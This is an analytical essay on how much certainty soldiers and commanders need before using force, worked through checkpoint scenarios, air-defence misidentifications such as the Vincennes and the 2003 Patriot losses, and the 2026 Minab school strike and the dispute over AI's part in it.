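If a bomber would kill four soldiers and a mistaken shot would kill one driver, simply balancing the expected deaths requires a 20% chance that the driver is a bomber before soldiers fire. A rule that guarantees civilians a minimum level of protection requires more than 50%. Soldiers who first notice the car at 200 metres may reach their deadline for deciding with only a 4% chance that the driver is a bomber and no good option, while an early alert can give them enough evidence to put the chance at 67%.

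The early alert also weakens the case for firing at long range. When there is only a 1% risk that waiting will lose the chance to stop the car, the formula for waiting requires 96% certainty before an immediate shot. At the 50-metre line, where that chance is about to disappear, the required certainty returns to 20%. These figures are somewhat too high, because the formula assumes that waiting would settle the question completely. Still, as the car gets closer, the soldiers need less certainty and usually have more evidence.

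The extra time helps only if soldiers have a way to use it. Software that detects a car at 1,000 metres helps little if the soldiers have rifles but no lights, flares or barriers. Some innocent drivers will ignore every signal. A US commander told Gaston of cases in which soldiers fired on a speeding car and then found that it was taking a pregnant woman to hospital. A barrier strong enough to stop a car would protect both the woman and the soldiers without anyone having to guess the driver's intent.

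Early warning can also lead soldiers to fire sooner. Soldiers who hear "possible car bomb" watch the car for the next 86 seconds with that idea in mind, and may take a hesitant driver for a bomber choosing a moment. A commander with an armed drone may prefer to hit the car at 1,000 metres, where the blast would not reach the troops. Since the American definition of imminence has no outer limit, the commander could call that self-defence. By the same reasoning, a force could strike a car before it left the garage because software had flagged it. The earlier a force fires, the more it relies on a forecast rather than on what its soldiers have seen.

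### Prediction as a ground for self-defence

Governments face this temptation on a larger scale. Deeks and colleagues expect them to use machine learning to estimate whether another state's preparations will lead to an attack, and how severe it would be. They see possible benefits. Health officials routinely compare the harms of false positives and false negatives, but leaders deciding on war probably do not do so in similar detail.

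The main obstacle is that there are few examples. There have been fairly few internationally recognised armed attacks since 1945, and their circumstances differ so much that one case may reveal little about the next. If a model predicted 20 attacks and 18 happened, its true success rate could still plausibly be as low as 70%. Also, because attacks are rare, most alarms from even a fairly accurate model could be false, as in the town where few residents were fighters.

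The choice of training examples builds a legal view into the model. A state that reads Article 51 permissively would train its model on different cases from a state that reads it strictly, and each model's warnings would reflect the policy of the state that trained it. An adversary could also plant false signals to provoke a strike on a third country.

Deeks and colleagues warn against a system that reports only that an attack is 90% likely, because leaders may act on the figure without knowing its basis. The system should at least list the troop movements, stockpiles and past behaviour behind the estimate, and Roscini agrees. Some lawyers accept that a state need not know where an attack will fall or what form it will take. But a principle quoted in the legal magazine JUSTICE requires, in such cases, "a reasonable and objective basis" for thinking the attack imminent, and an unexplained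 percentage is hard to present as one.

Grimal and Pollard (2022), in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, take the opposite view, which they call "highly provocative". They would let AI systems with a physical form lawfully authorise pre-emptive force against grave threats that are not yet imminent. According to Roscini, they argue in part that striking early serves the greater good if a machine has analysed every move and correctly predicted every outcome.

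Roscini answers that this confuses probability with certainty. An international crisis has countless variables, unlike a chess game, which has two players and fixed rules. This reply weakens somewhat as forecasting improves, but Roscini's other reply does not. Even if an attack were certain to come at some distant date, the threatened state would have to show that only force could prevent it, and a longer warning leaves more time for negotiation, sanctions or stronger defences. The same reasoning applies to the checkpoint example.

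The last-window test is the best answer to that reply, because the time left to act can be much shorter than the time until the attack. If a state is about to move its weapons into bunkers that nobody can destroy, a year's warning may leave only a week in which force would work. But when the attack is still a year away, the justification for force depends almost entirely on intent, the element that sensors measure worst. A contributor to the international law site Völkerrechtsblog argues that even this test requires that leaders have irrevocably committed to an attack, and found no concrete evidence of that in Iran's case.

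Schmitt originally required that an attack be "almost certainly going to occur". By 2025 he accepted that a state can tolerate more uncertainty when the feared harm is catastrophic, as with nuclear weapons. This is the balancing approach again, and it has the same weakness when the feared harm is very large. It may also understate the harm of a mistake, since a mistaken strike on another state can start the war it was meant to prevent.

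### Three possible rules

A force could adopt one or more of three rules for early alerts. It could let an alert trigger only further checks, require an observed act before anyone fires, or make soldiers hold fire until the last moment when they can still stop the attack.

Suppose the checkpoint has an aid that flags 90% of bombers and 10% of innocent drivers. Per 10,000 cars, the results would be:

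| Soldiers fire on | Innocent drivers shot | Bombers shot |
|---|---|---|
| Every car the aid flags | 998 | 18 |
| Every driver who ignores the light | 499 | 20 |
| Every driver who ignores the light and the flare | 100 | 20 |
| Only drivers who also go round the barrier | 10 | 20 |

If alerts trigger only checks, each of the 998 drivers wrongly flagged faces a signal and a short delay. The two bombers that the aid misses still have to pass the ordinary signals. Deeks and colleagues similarly recommend limiting automatic cyber defences to the smallest response that halts an attack until a person can assess it.

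But this rule discards evidence. Of the drivers who ignore both the light and the flare, 17% are bombers. Of those the aid has also flagged, 64% would be bombers, enough to justify firing before the car reaches the barrier. The 64% figure assumes that the aid is no more likely to flag innocent drivers who miss signals than other innocent drivers. An aid that reacts to fast or erratic driving would probably flag many of the innocent drivers who miss signals. If it flagged half of them, the share of bombers would fall to 26%. A force should know which figure is closer to the truth before it lets an alert count towards a decision to fire.

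Requiring an observed act prevents soldiers from firing on a forecast alone. This requirement alone would not have saved the Afghan farmers, because running, digging and carrying a can are all observed acts. The act must also be one that innocent people rarely perform, such as driving round a barrier after two warnings. Even violent acts can be misread. In 1962, American depth charges exploded near a Soviet submarine, but one officer refused to treat them as proof of war and blocked the launch of a nuclear torpedo.

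Some attacks also involve no visible act until it is too late to stop them. A British soldier who served in a part of Iraq with 50 roadside bombs a week told Gaston that troops could fire at once on someone watching them with a phone "if you knew without a doubt" that the person was about to set off a bomb. A strict observed-act rule might force that soldier to wait for the explosion.

Under the last-feasible-moment rule, soldiers wait as long as possible before firing, which fits the *Caroline* formula and gives drivers the most chances to stop. But the rule doesn't specify how sure soldiers must be that a driver is a bomber, so it needs a separate evidence threshold. A patrol that has had time only to flash a light reaches its last moment with a 4% chance that the driver is a bomber. The rule also lets badly prepared forces fire sooner, since a checkpoint without a barrier reaches its last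 moment earlier. Heller raises the same problem for states, asking whether one that cannot destroy bunkers may lawfully strike earlier than one that can.

Waiting also puts soldiers at risk. Suppose that holding fire until the barrier, rather than firing after the flare, lets two of the 20 bombers through, and each kills four soldiers. Waiting would then save 90 innocent drivers but lead to the deaths of eight soldiers. A commander would have to value a soldier's life at more than 11 times a driver's to prefer firing after the flare.

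The three rules work better together. An alert would start the checks, the soldiers would need to see an act that few innocent people commit, and the soldiers would hold their fire for as long as they safely could. This assumes that there is someone to warn and time for a reply, but a drone has no driver to see a flare, and a missile may arrive before anyone has finished reading the alert.

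## Air and missile defence: deciding in seconds

Machine classification has shaped decisions to fire in air and missile defence for longer than in any other area of warfare. The crew of a radar-guided battery usually sees its target only as a symbol that software has put on a screen, and may have a minute or less to act. Missing a threat can also be deadly. In 1991 a software fault kept a Patriot battery at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, from tracking an Iraqi Scud missile. The Scud hit an army barracks and killed 28 Americans, according to a US government report quoted by The Register (2004).

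### From detection to firing

Ships and land batteries go through roughly the same five steps. Software carries out much of this process, but the rules of engagement determine what action follows from its output.

| Step | What the machine does | What the rules settle |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Finds and tracks an object | Very little |
| Classify | Compares its speed, height and path with known threats | The default label for an unknown track |
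| Check identity | Sends a coded query that friendly aircraft answer | Whether silence counts against the track |
| Warn | Shows how much time is left | Which warnings the crew must give if time allows |
| Engage | Recommends a launch, or launches | Who may approve, and whether the system fires unless someone stops it |

According to MIT Technology Review, Patriot shows its conclusions to the operator as icons and exchanges coded identification friend or foe (IFF) signals with friendly aircraft. A correct reply to an encrypted query is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but no reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because transponders fail and airliners do not carry the military codes.

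Commanders adjust to the threat level partly through three standard orders. Under "weapons hold", a crew may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight", it may also fire at targets it has identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", it may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly. This last order is hard to reconcile with the legal presumption of civilian status unless commanders have first cleared airliners from the area.

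Letting Patriot fire by itself unless the operator stops it is a separate choice, and the case for it depends on how quickly tracks appear. If missiles arrive every 10 seconds and a person needs 20 seconds to check each one, half of them go unchecked. The same person can check every unknown track when only one appears every ten minutes.

The military lawyer W. Hays Parks, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute in 1989, argued that rules of engagement can never set a threshold that automatically authorises force, except when the other side fires first. Air defence software does contain such thresholds. Once a track meets the programmed criteria for a missile, the system classes it as one, and a crew under attack has little time to question the classification. The criteria then work as rules of engagement, even if no commander has reviewed them as such.

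### USS Stark and USS Vincennes

On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with Exocet missiles, apparently by mistake, and killed 37 sailors. The Stark did not fire back. American commanders in the Persian Gulf then received revised rules, which stressed that they did not have to wait to be fired on before they fired.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reproduces parts of the rules and orders in force at the time. Crews needed positive identification before declaring an aircraft hostile and firing, unless it committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. They had to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". The orders also warned that a suicide attacker would probably seem normal until the last moment. An Iranian airliner was therefore assumed to be an enemy from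 the start, and normal behaviour did little to clear it.

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military and civilian aircraft shared. The Airbus, on a scheduled flight to Dubai, was 27 minutes late. Less than eight minutes after take-off, two missiles from the cruiser hit it, killing all 290 people on board.

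The ship's combat system, Aegis, recorded the flight from start to finish. Its data differed sharply from what the crew reported.

| | Aegis data | Crew's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Identity signal | A civilian code throughout | A military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Height at launch | Above 12,000 feet and climbing | About 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 knots and rising |
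| Path | Inside the air corridor | Turning to attack |

The military code probably came from an aircraft on the ground, because an operator had left the identification query pointed at the airport after the Airbus moved on. A sailor checked the timetable for civilian flights but missed this one, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and Bandar Abbas and Dubai had a time difference, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*. One officer called out that the track might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge it.

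Navy medical experts suggested that stress had led to "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once the sailor reporting the track was sure it was an F-14, he unconsciously distorted the data to fit. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats had the correct height on the console in front of him but did not look. He testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything", because he reacted to people he trusted. The large screens that Rogers and his senior officers used could not show height.

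### What the inquiry found

The inquiry concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. It also found that he had acted prudently. He had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the track and deciding to fire, and the gun battle took up much of his attention. The inquiry found no negligence by any American and held that Iran shared the blame because it had let an airliner fly low near a battle.

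Two senior officers who reviewed the report disagreed about how much the false readings mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it. He reasoned that even without the F-14 label, the track would have remained an assumed enemy by default, and the crew would probably have done the same. If Crowe was right, better operators might not have saved the aircraft.

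Crowe listed the facts that Rogers could not discount: the aircraft had come from a military airfield, was heading straight for the ship, emitted no radar signals that would have identified it, and ignored warnings. These facts also fit an ordinary airliner. The Vincennes had moved to within about a mile of the centre of the air route, so anything following that route from Bandar Abbas would have flown towards it. The inquiry thought the pilots were probably too busy after take-off to monitor the distress frequency, and found that the warnings did not clearly identify the aircraft they were meant for. Facts that fit an airliner as well as an attacker have a likelihood ratio of about 1, so adding more of them does not make an attack more likely.

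Rogers had reasons to expect an attack. Iranian fighters had flown during a battle with American ships in April, and intelligence reports had warned of trouble over the Fourth of July weekend. But F-14s had flown a patrol from Bandar Abbas on each of the previous eight days, and the last confirmed Iranian air attack on shipping was in February, so even a correct identification as an F-14 would have been weak evidence of an attack. By the threshold formula, a ship expecting an attack as deadly as the one on the Stark should be about 89% sure that it is under attack before firing at what may be an airliner carrying 290 people.

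Six months later, two American fighter crews over the Mediterranean got better evidence. According to Parks, they turned away from a pair of approaching Libyan fighters five times, and each time the Libyans turned back towards them. The Americans then shot both down. An aircraft following a route does not keep turning towards another aircraft. The Vincennes could not have run the same test, because a ship at 30 knots covers only two nautical miles in four minutes.

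The inquiry recommended leaving the rules of engagement unchanged, but Crist ordered a correction to the instruction to label every track from Iran an assumed enemy. The inquiry also called for exercises with simulated airliners and a review of whether the large screens should show altitude. It observed that the Navy had designed its identification tools mainly for the open ocean, and that its weapons often reacted faster than its sensors could evaluate a target.

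The crew's errors also shaped the first public account. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe told reporters that the aircraft had been diving and outside its corridor. Without the Aegis tapes, investigators would have relied mainly on the crew's memories.

### Patriot in Iraq

The combat system on the Vincennes had correct data, but the crew misinterpreted it. In Iraq in 2003, crews trusted software that had misclassified friendly aircraft.

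A Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado as it returned to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March, killing both airmen. The software had classed the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists several causes:

- **Classification criteria.** They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were therefore very broad. The British board of inquiry thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.
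- **Identification.** The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew did not know about. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode.
- **Isolation.** The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture.
- **Training.** Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms.

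The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the symbol on the screen showed a missile coming straight at them, and their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command found they had followed those rules. The British board accepted this finding but concluded that the rules were not robust enough to protect friendly aircraft.

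Another Patriot battery killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 after classifying the jet as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, the pilot of an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused any damage or loss of life. But the board criticised its largely automatic way of operating, which was designed for heavy missile attacks and poorly matched to this war. Over 30 days, crews faced about one enemy missile every three days among 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. The board recommended giving operators more control.

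Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about 0.005%. Those two were among only 11 engagements, which matches the 18% rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. An operator looking at a missile symbol needs the larger figure, because it measures how often Patriot's engagements were against friendly aircraft.

### Misidentifications since 2024

On 22 December 2024, Houthi forces in Yemen fired drones and missiles at an American carrier group in the Red Sea. The Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg then mistook an F/A-18 returning to the carrier for a cruise missile and shot it down. Both aviators ejected safely. A second missile from the cruiser passed within one or two plane lengths of another F/A-18.

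The ship's IFF and its data link with other units had both been failing for weeks. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the sailors on watch did not know the IFF was not working. A broken IFF can fail to identify friendly aircraft, and the sailors also believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement.

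The cruiser Gettysburg had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) identifies a lack of joint training as one of several failings that contributed. Other ships had the same IFF software problem, so the same mistake could have happened on them. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

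Investigators judged the captain's decision "neither responsible nor prudent" when measured against all the information available to him. The 1988 inquiry had excused Rogers on the basis of the information "available to and used by" him. Rogers might have fared worse under the newer test, because the correct height was on consoles in the same room. The newer test also suits decision aids better, because it gives a commander a reason to make sure the information a machine records reaches the person who decides.

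On 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es while Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking. All six aviators survived, according to U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). Central Command referred to "Kuwaiti air defenses", but people familiar with the matter suspect that a Kuwaiti fighter jet shot them down (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*). Binnie (2026), in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, reports that Iranian pilots claim their intrusion caused the confusion.

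On 4 December 2026 an American fighter shot down an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. The US military blamed "incorrect targeting" (Phillips, *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft*, 2026). *CENTCOM confirms American F-16 that crashed near Strait of Hormuz was downed* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) reports that this too happened amid drone and missile threats. The public accounts do not show what part software played in either case.

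### Matching the setting to the airspace

A rough calculation shows why one setting cannot suit every situation. The table assumes that enemy missiles never answer an IFF query and that one friendly flight in 100 has a faulty transponder. The raid is hypothetical, and the second row uses the totals from Iraq.

| Situation | Missiles | Friendly flights | Friendly flights that do not answer | Chance that a silent track is a missile |
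|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy raid | 50 | 100 | 1 | 98% |
| Iraq, 2003 | 9 | 41,000 | 410 | 2% |

With the same equipment, a crew that fired at every track that did not answer a military query would almost always be right in the raid and almost always wrong in Iraq. Including airliners, which cannot answer such a query, would make the share of correct shots in Iraq even lower.

Classification software also uses a track's flight path, which helps a great deal if the criteria are narrow. If one in 20 of the silent friendly flights matched a broad missile profile, the chance that a matching track was a missile would rise to 31%. If a narrower profile matched only one in 200 of those flights and still caught every missile, the chance would be 81%. This supports the British board's view that the criteria should have fitted the Iraqi threat.

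Simply counting lives could still favour the broad profile. If each missile would kill 28 people, as at Dhahran, and each aircraft carried two, firing at every match would save 252 people and kill 41. In many cases, though, the crew could first query the track again, call another unit or wait a few seconds. Such checks are least practical in a heavy raid, when silence is also the best evidence of a threat.

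A force therefore needs to tighten its settings after a raid as readily as it loosened them before. A raid in crowded airspace, as in the Red Sea and over Kuwait, is a harder problem. The Defense Science Board had expected batteries in future wars to face missiles and aircraft at the same time, as in these cases. A force could set different thresholds for different kinds of track and allow automatic fire only on those that no aircraft could plausibly produce. This would reduce the risk of firing on an aircraft but not remove it, since Patriot once mistook an F/A-18 for a ballistic missile.

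Another safeguard is to reserve corridors for returning aircraft. Rules of engagement often set such routes, along with heights and speeds, and the board recommended them after the 2003 losses. They work only if route planners and battery operators share information. The Tornado was following the published procedure for returning to base, but whoever wrote it had not accounted for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

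## Planned strikes and outdated information: the Minab school

Staff planning a strike on a building usually have days to check the target, while a ship's crew may have a minute to identify an aircraft. Nobody inside the building is about to attack, so imminence is not at issue, and the strike's lawfulness depends on whether the building is a military objective. The ICRC's 2009 test ties the required certainty to what an attacker can reasonably achieve, so the required certainty for a fixed site is high.

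The formula for waiting supports the same conclusion. In the earlier example of 100 possible barracks, planners who had to strike now or never needed to be 75% sure that a building was a barracks. If waiting a day would reduce the benefit by only 1%, they would need to be 99.7% sure before striking without a check that could settle the question.

A state that chooses when to start a war can check a record beforehand without alerting the enemy. The check therefore need not sacrifice surprise, which planners may object to losing through delay because boats leave port and troops disperse once a war begins.

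### The strike of 28 February

The United States and Israel chose when to attack Iran. On the first morning of the attack, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz. US forces were striking a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard on the same block. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) describes teachers phoning parents to come and collect their children after news arrived that bombs were falling on Tehran. One father collected his son and heard the explosions about ten minutes after leaving.

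Accounts differ on whether two or three missiles hit the school. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, which counts three, asks whether anyone reassessed the target after the first. According to the monitoring group Airwars (2026), a teacher who survived said the second missile came less than a minute later. If so, there was almost no time to reassess, so any useful check had to come before the launch.

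The death toll is also disputed. The New York Times (2026) quoted Iranian officials who put it at 175 or more, while Amnesty International (2026) used 168. Minab's prosecutor later lowered the official count.

| Who counted | Dead | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian officials, early March | At least 175 | Most of them children |
| Iranian authorities, March | 168 | More than 100 of them children |
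| Minab's prosecutor, April | 156 | 120 pupils, 26 teachers, 7 parents, 2 other adults and an unborn child |
| Airwars, October | 157 to 168 | 157 identified by name, 123 of them children |

Some news reports list 168 children and 14 adults. They probably mistake the earlier total for the number of children, since both later counts include between 120 and 123 children. The two most detailed counts are similar, and Airwars looked for independent sources for the names on the prosecutor's list.

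### How the label stayed wrong

The school building once belonged to the base. Satellite images examined by the New York Times show that a fence went up between them sometime from 2013 to 2016. The watchtowers near the building disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field appeared on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets for the US military, still labelled the building a military target. Officers at Central Command used its data to create the coordinates for the strike. When DIA data are old, officers are supposed to check them against current imagery from another agency. People briefed on the investigation told the newspaper in March that it was still unclear why nobody had done so.

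The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that at least one analyst flagged the change in 2019, but in a digital tool with no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without correcting its entry in the database. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

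The planners reportedly used seven-year-old imagery. It would date from about 2019, when the fence and the sports field were already there, so outdated pictures cannot be the whole explanation. To see that the building had changed, someone would also have had to question its label or compare the pictures with even older ones.

Central Command had another chance to catch the mistake. The software staff used to develop targets displayed alerts telling them to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which relays a CNN report. Senior commanders bypassed these alerts and approved the strikes. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war (Zachary Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence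 tied to strike*).

These sources are anonymous, and they describe warnings about the age of the intelligence. Nobody has reported that a commander knew the building was a school. Still, a commander who sees such a warning knows the evidence may no longer be accurate, and a current image would have shown a playground.

It is also unclear whether anyone ordered target vetting, an optional check on the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable.

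Some former officials blame staff cuts. Hegseth had made a 90% cut to the teams that help commanders avoid civilian harm, according to Michigan Public (2026). Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian protection office from 2024, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped its work on updating the lists of protected sites. But Bryant also said the list was known to be out of date while he was there, and the 2019 note went astray long before Hegseth took office. The error therefore predates the cuts, although they removed people who might have caught it.

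### The dispute over AI's part

Many people blamed AI because US forces had used it heavily that day. In March, officials told the New York Times that the mistake was human error and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. A week later, Albergotti (2026) gave a fuller account in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, based on former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. The base was probably on a target list the United States had compiled over decades, whereas the military's AI mostly helps identify unknown or moving targets. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

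In October, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and overreliance on AI. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays these findings.

The two accounts can be reconciled because they concern different stages. People entered the label and failed to correct it, so AI did not create the false information. Overreliance on AI is also a human failing, but it concerns the later stage, when staff should have caught the mistake. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI can amplify existing failures. Just Security warns that a system such as Maven may have given an old classification "a false aura of analytical confidence".

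If Maven recommended a building because the database listed it as military, the recommendation would only repeat the database entry. Under Bayes' rule, its likelihood ratio given that entry would be 1, so it would add no evidence that the building was military. An officer who counted the entry and the recommendation as two pieces of evidence would be wrongly assuming that the AI had checked the entry.

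Maven very probably had some role in the strike. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran up to that point. But "supported" can refer to many different tasks. The Arms Control Association mentions suggesting munitions, for example, which does not involve deciding what a building is.

AI may also have contributed by helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in a day. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely performed as programmed and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. This is plausible, but commanders decided how many targets to strike on the first day and could have left out those with old records.

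Armed forces made this kind of mistake long before they had Maven. When NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the CIA had supplied the wrong location and military planners assumed the agency had verified it. To show that AI made matters worse at Minab, investigators would need to establish what Maven displayed about the building, whether it passed on the alert about old intelligence, and which checks staff skipped because of Maven.

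### The unpublished inquiry and the UN mission

The Pentagon gave its investigation to a general from outside Central Command, who reportedly submitted a first version in April. Central Command then kept the report, which a US official told CNN needed more work because the failures went back years and involved several layers of mistakes. In July, lawmakers demanded the findings, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. By October, Hegseth's advisers had told staff that the report would not be released until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest, although it had been almost finished for months. At the end of November there was still no news of its release. By comparison, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details less than a month after an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul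 in 2021.

CNN also found that the military had not ordered the last stage of its usual damage assessment, in which DIA analysts review all the intelligence on a strike. The US official said an independent inquiry had to replace that stage. Keeping the DIA from judging a strike that used its own data makes some sense, but one of CNN's sources said both reviews could have gone ahead at the same time.

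According to the same sources, Central Command shared what investigators learned from interviews with only a handful of officers, though the information could have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes. One wrong database entry is evidence that others of the same age may be wrong, so those commanders had good reason to want the findings quickly.

In September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, a much harsher conclusion than American officials had reached. The mission considered the school "clearly identifiable" and found that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department rejected the report as not credible.

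Just Security disagrees with the mission much more about whether the strike was a crime than about whether it violated the laws of war. It considers failing to verify a fixed site with current intelligence a separate violation from hitting a civilian object. But the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge, and relying on an old database entry falls well short of that. Just Security considers a court martial for dereliction of duty more realistic, because prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone meant to hit a school.

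The reported warnings are the best public support for the mission's view. A commander who never learned that the intelligence was old may have been negligent, but one who saw the alert and approved the strike anyway took a known risk. Whether that amounts to a war crime depends on how specific the alert was and whether a court would accept knowledge of a risk in place of knowledge that the building was a school.

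### How fast evidence ages

A correct label can become less reliable every year after an analyst enters it. If 2% of military sites pass into civilian use each year, the probability that a label is still correct after ten years is 0.98^10, or about 82%. The table also shows a slower and a faster rate of change.

| Age of the label | 0.5% change each year | 2% change each year | 5% change each year |
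|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |
| 5 years | 98% | 90% | 77% |
| 10 years | 95% | 82% | 60% |
| 20 years | 90% | 67% | 36% |

These figures assume that every label was originally right and that no site changes back. The rates are invented, but a force could estimate its own by checking a random sample of old entries against current images. If 73 of 400 ten-year-old entries were wrong, the yearly rate would be about 2%. The force would need separate estimates for different kinds of site, since an office on the edge of a base is much more likely to become a school than a missile silo is.

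War can also make buildings change use faster. Families who have lost their homes may move into an empty barracks within days, so a label that was reliable in peacetime may need rechecking every week.

An 82% probability passes both Norway's "more likely than not" test and the 75% threshold from the barracks example. But the odds that the label is right are only about 4.5 to 1. A strike based on the label alone is therefore justified only if the harm from a mistake would be less than about 4.5 times the benefit of a correct strike. The strike in Minab killed more than 150 people, and destroying one building at the edge of a naval base would rarely bring a benefit close to a quarter of that harm.

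### What a maximum age would require

A force could refuse to strike on evidence older than a set limit. The limit depends on how quickly conditions at the target change and how certain the force must be before it strikes.

| Sites that change use each year | Maximum age for 95% certainty | Maximum age for 99% certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10 years | 2 years |
| 2% | 2.5 years | 6 months |
| 5% | 1 year | 10 weeks |

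Such a rule would work only if time were counted from when someone last observed the site. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times without changing its entry, and if each review had reset the date, the label would have looked recent. Location and use would also need separate dates, because someone can confirm from a new photograph that a building is still standing without checking what it is used for.

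The 2019 note contradicted the older label, so it should have put the target on hold whatever the limit was. This separate safeguard works only if the tools in which analysts record their observations feed into the planners' database.

The commanders' response to the alerts suggests that the limit should also remove an expired target from the strike list until someone has rechecked it. The rule would need exceptions, for instance for a missile site that is about to fire. But if a commander could waive it merely to save time, it would have changed nothing at Minab. If waivers were allowed only when the target posed an imminent threat, almost no planned strikes on buildings would qualify.

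The rule would take staff time, but perhaps less than commanders fear. If rechecking a target takes half an hour, 1,000 targets take 500 hours, or one ten-hour day for 50 analysts. The New York Times reports that the two main agencies have dozens or even hundreds of analysts posted to the combatant commands. Seventeen analysts could recheck the later average of about 340 targets a day. Difficult sites would take longer, and some would need a new satellite pass, but many of the first day's targets had been on file for years.

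Checking old labels against current images could greatly reduce errors. Suppose 1,000 sites have ten-year-old labels, 817 of which are still right, and the check flags 90% of the sites that have changed and 10% of those that have not. It would hold back 165 of the 183 wrongly labelled sites and 82 that are still military. Of the sites still cleared for attack, about 98% would be military, up from 82%. But 18 civilian sites would remain on the list, so a force that needs 99% certainty would also have to check another source.

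### What changed afterwards

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises another Bloomberg report, the system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has also added more public information to the process and strengthened procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

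These changes address the right failure. Public information is separate from the DIA's records, so checking it can reveal errors that rechecking the database would miss. Such a check would have worked well for a school with a long online presence, but it is less reliable for a clinic in a village with no internet, where finding nothing online is weak evidence of what a building is.

Maven still cannot correct the military's official intelligence databases. If it flags a building as a probable school, someone has to change the entry by hand, or the same mistake may appear in the next target list. Commanders, not Maven, still decide whether to remove a target. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that old intelligence will lead to deadly mistakes.

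Busy staff might soon learn to dismiss the new flags, as happened with the old alerts. Suppose the check in the earlier example examines 1,000 sites whose labels are only a year old, and 20 of them have changed use. It would flag 18 of those 20 and 98 sites that had not changed, so about five in six flags would be false alarms. But checking each flag would take an analyst only half an hour, or 58 hours for all 116, while each correct flag could save a building full of people.

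## What human review adds

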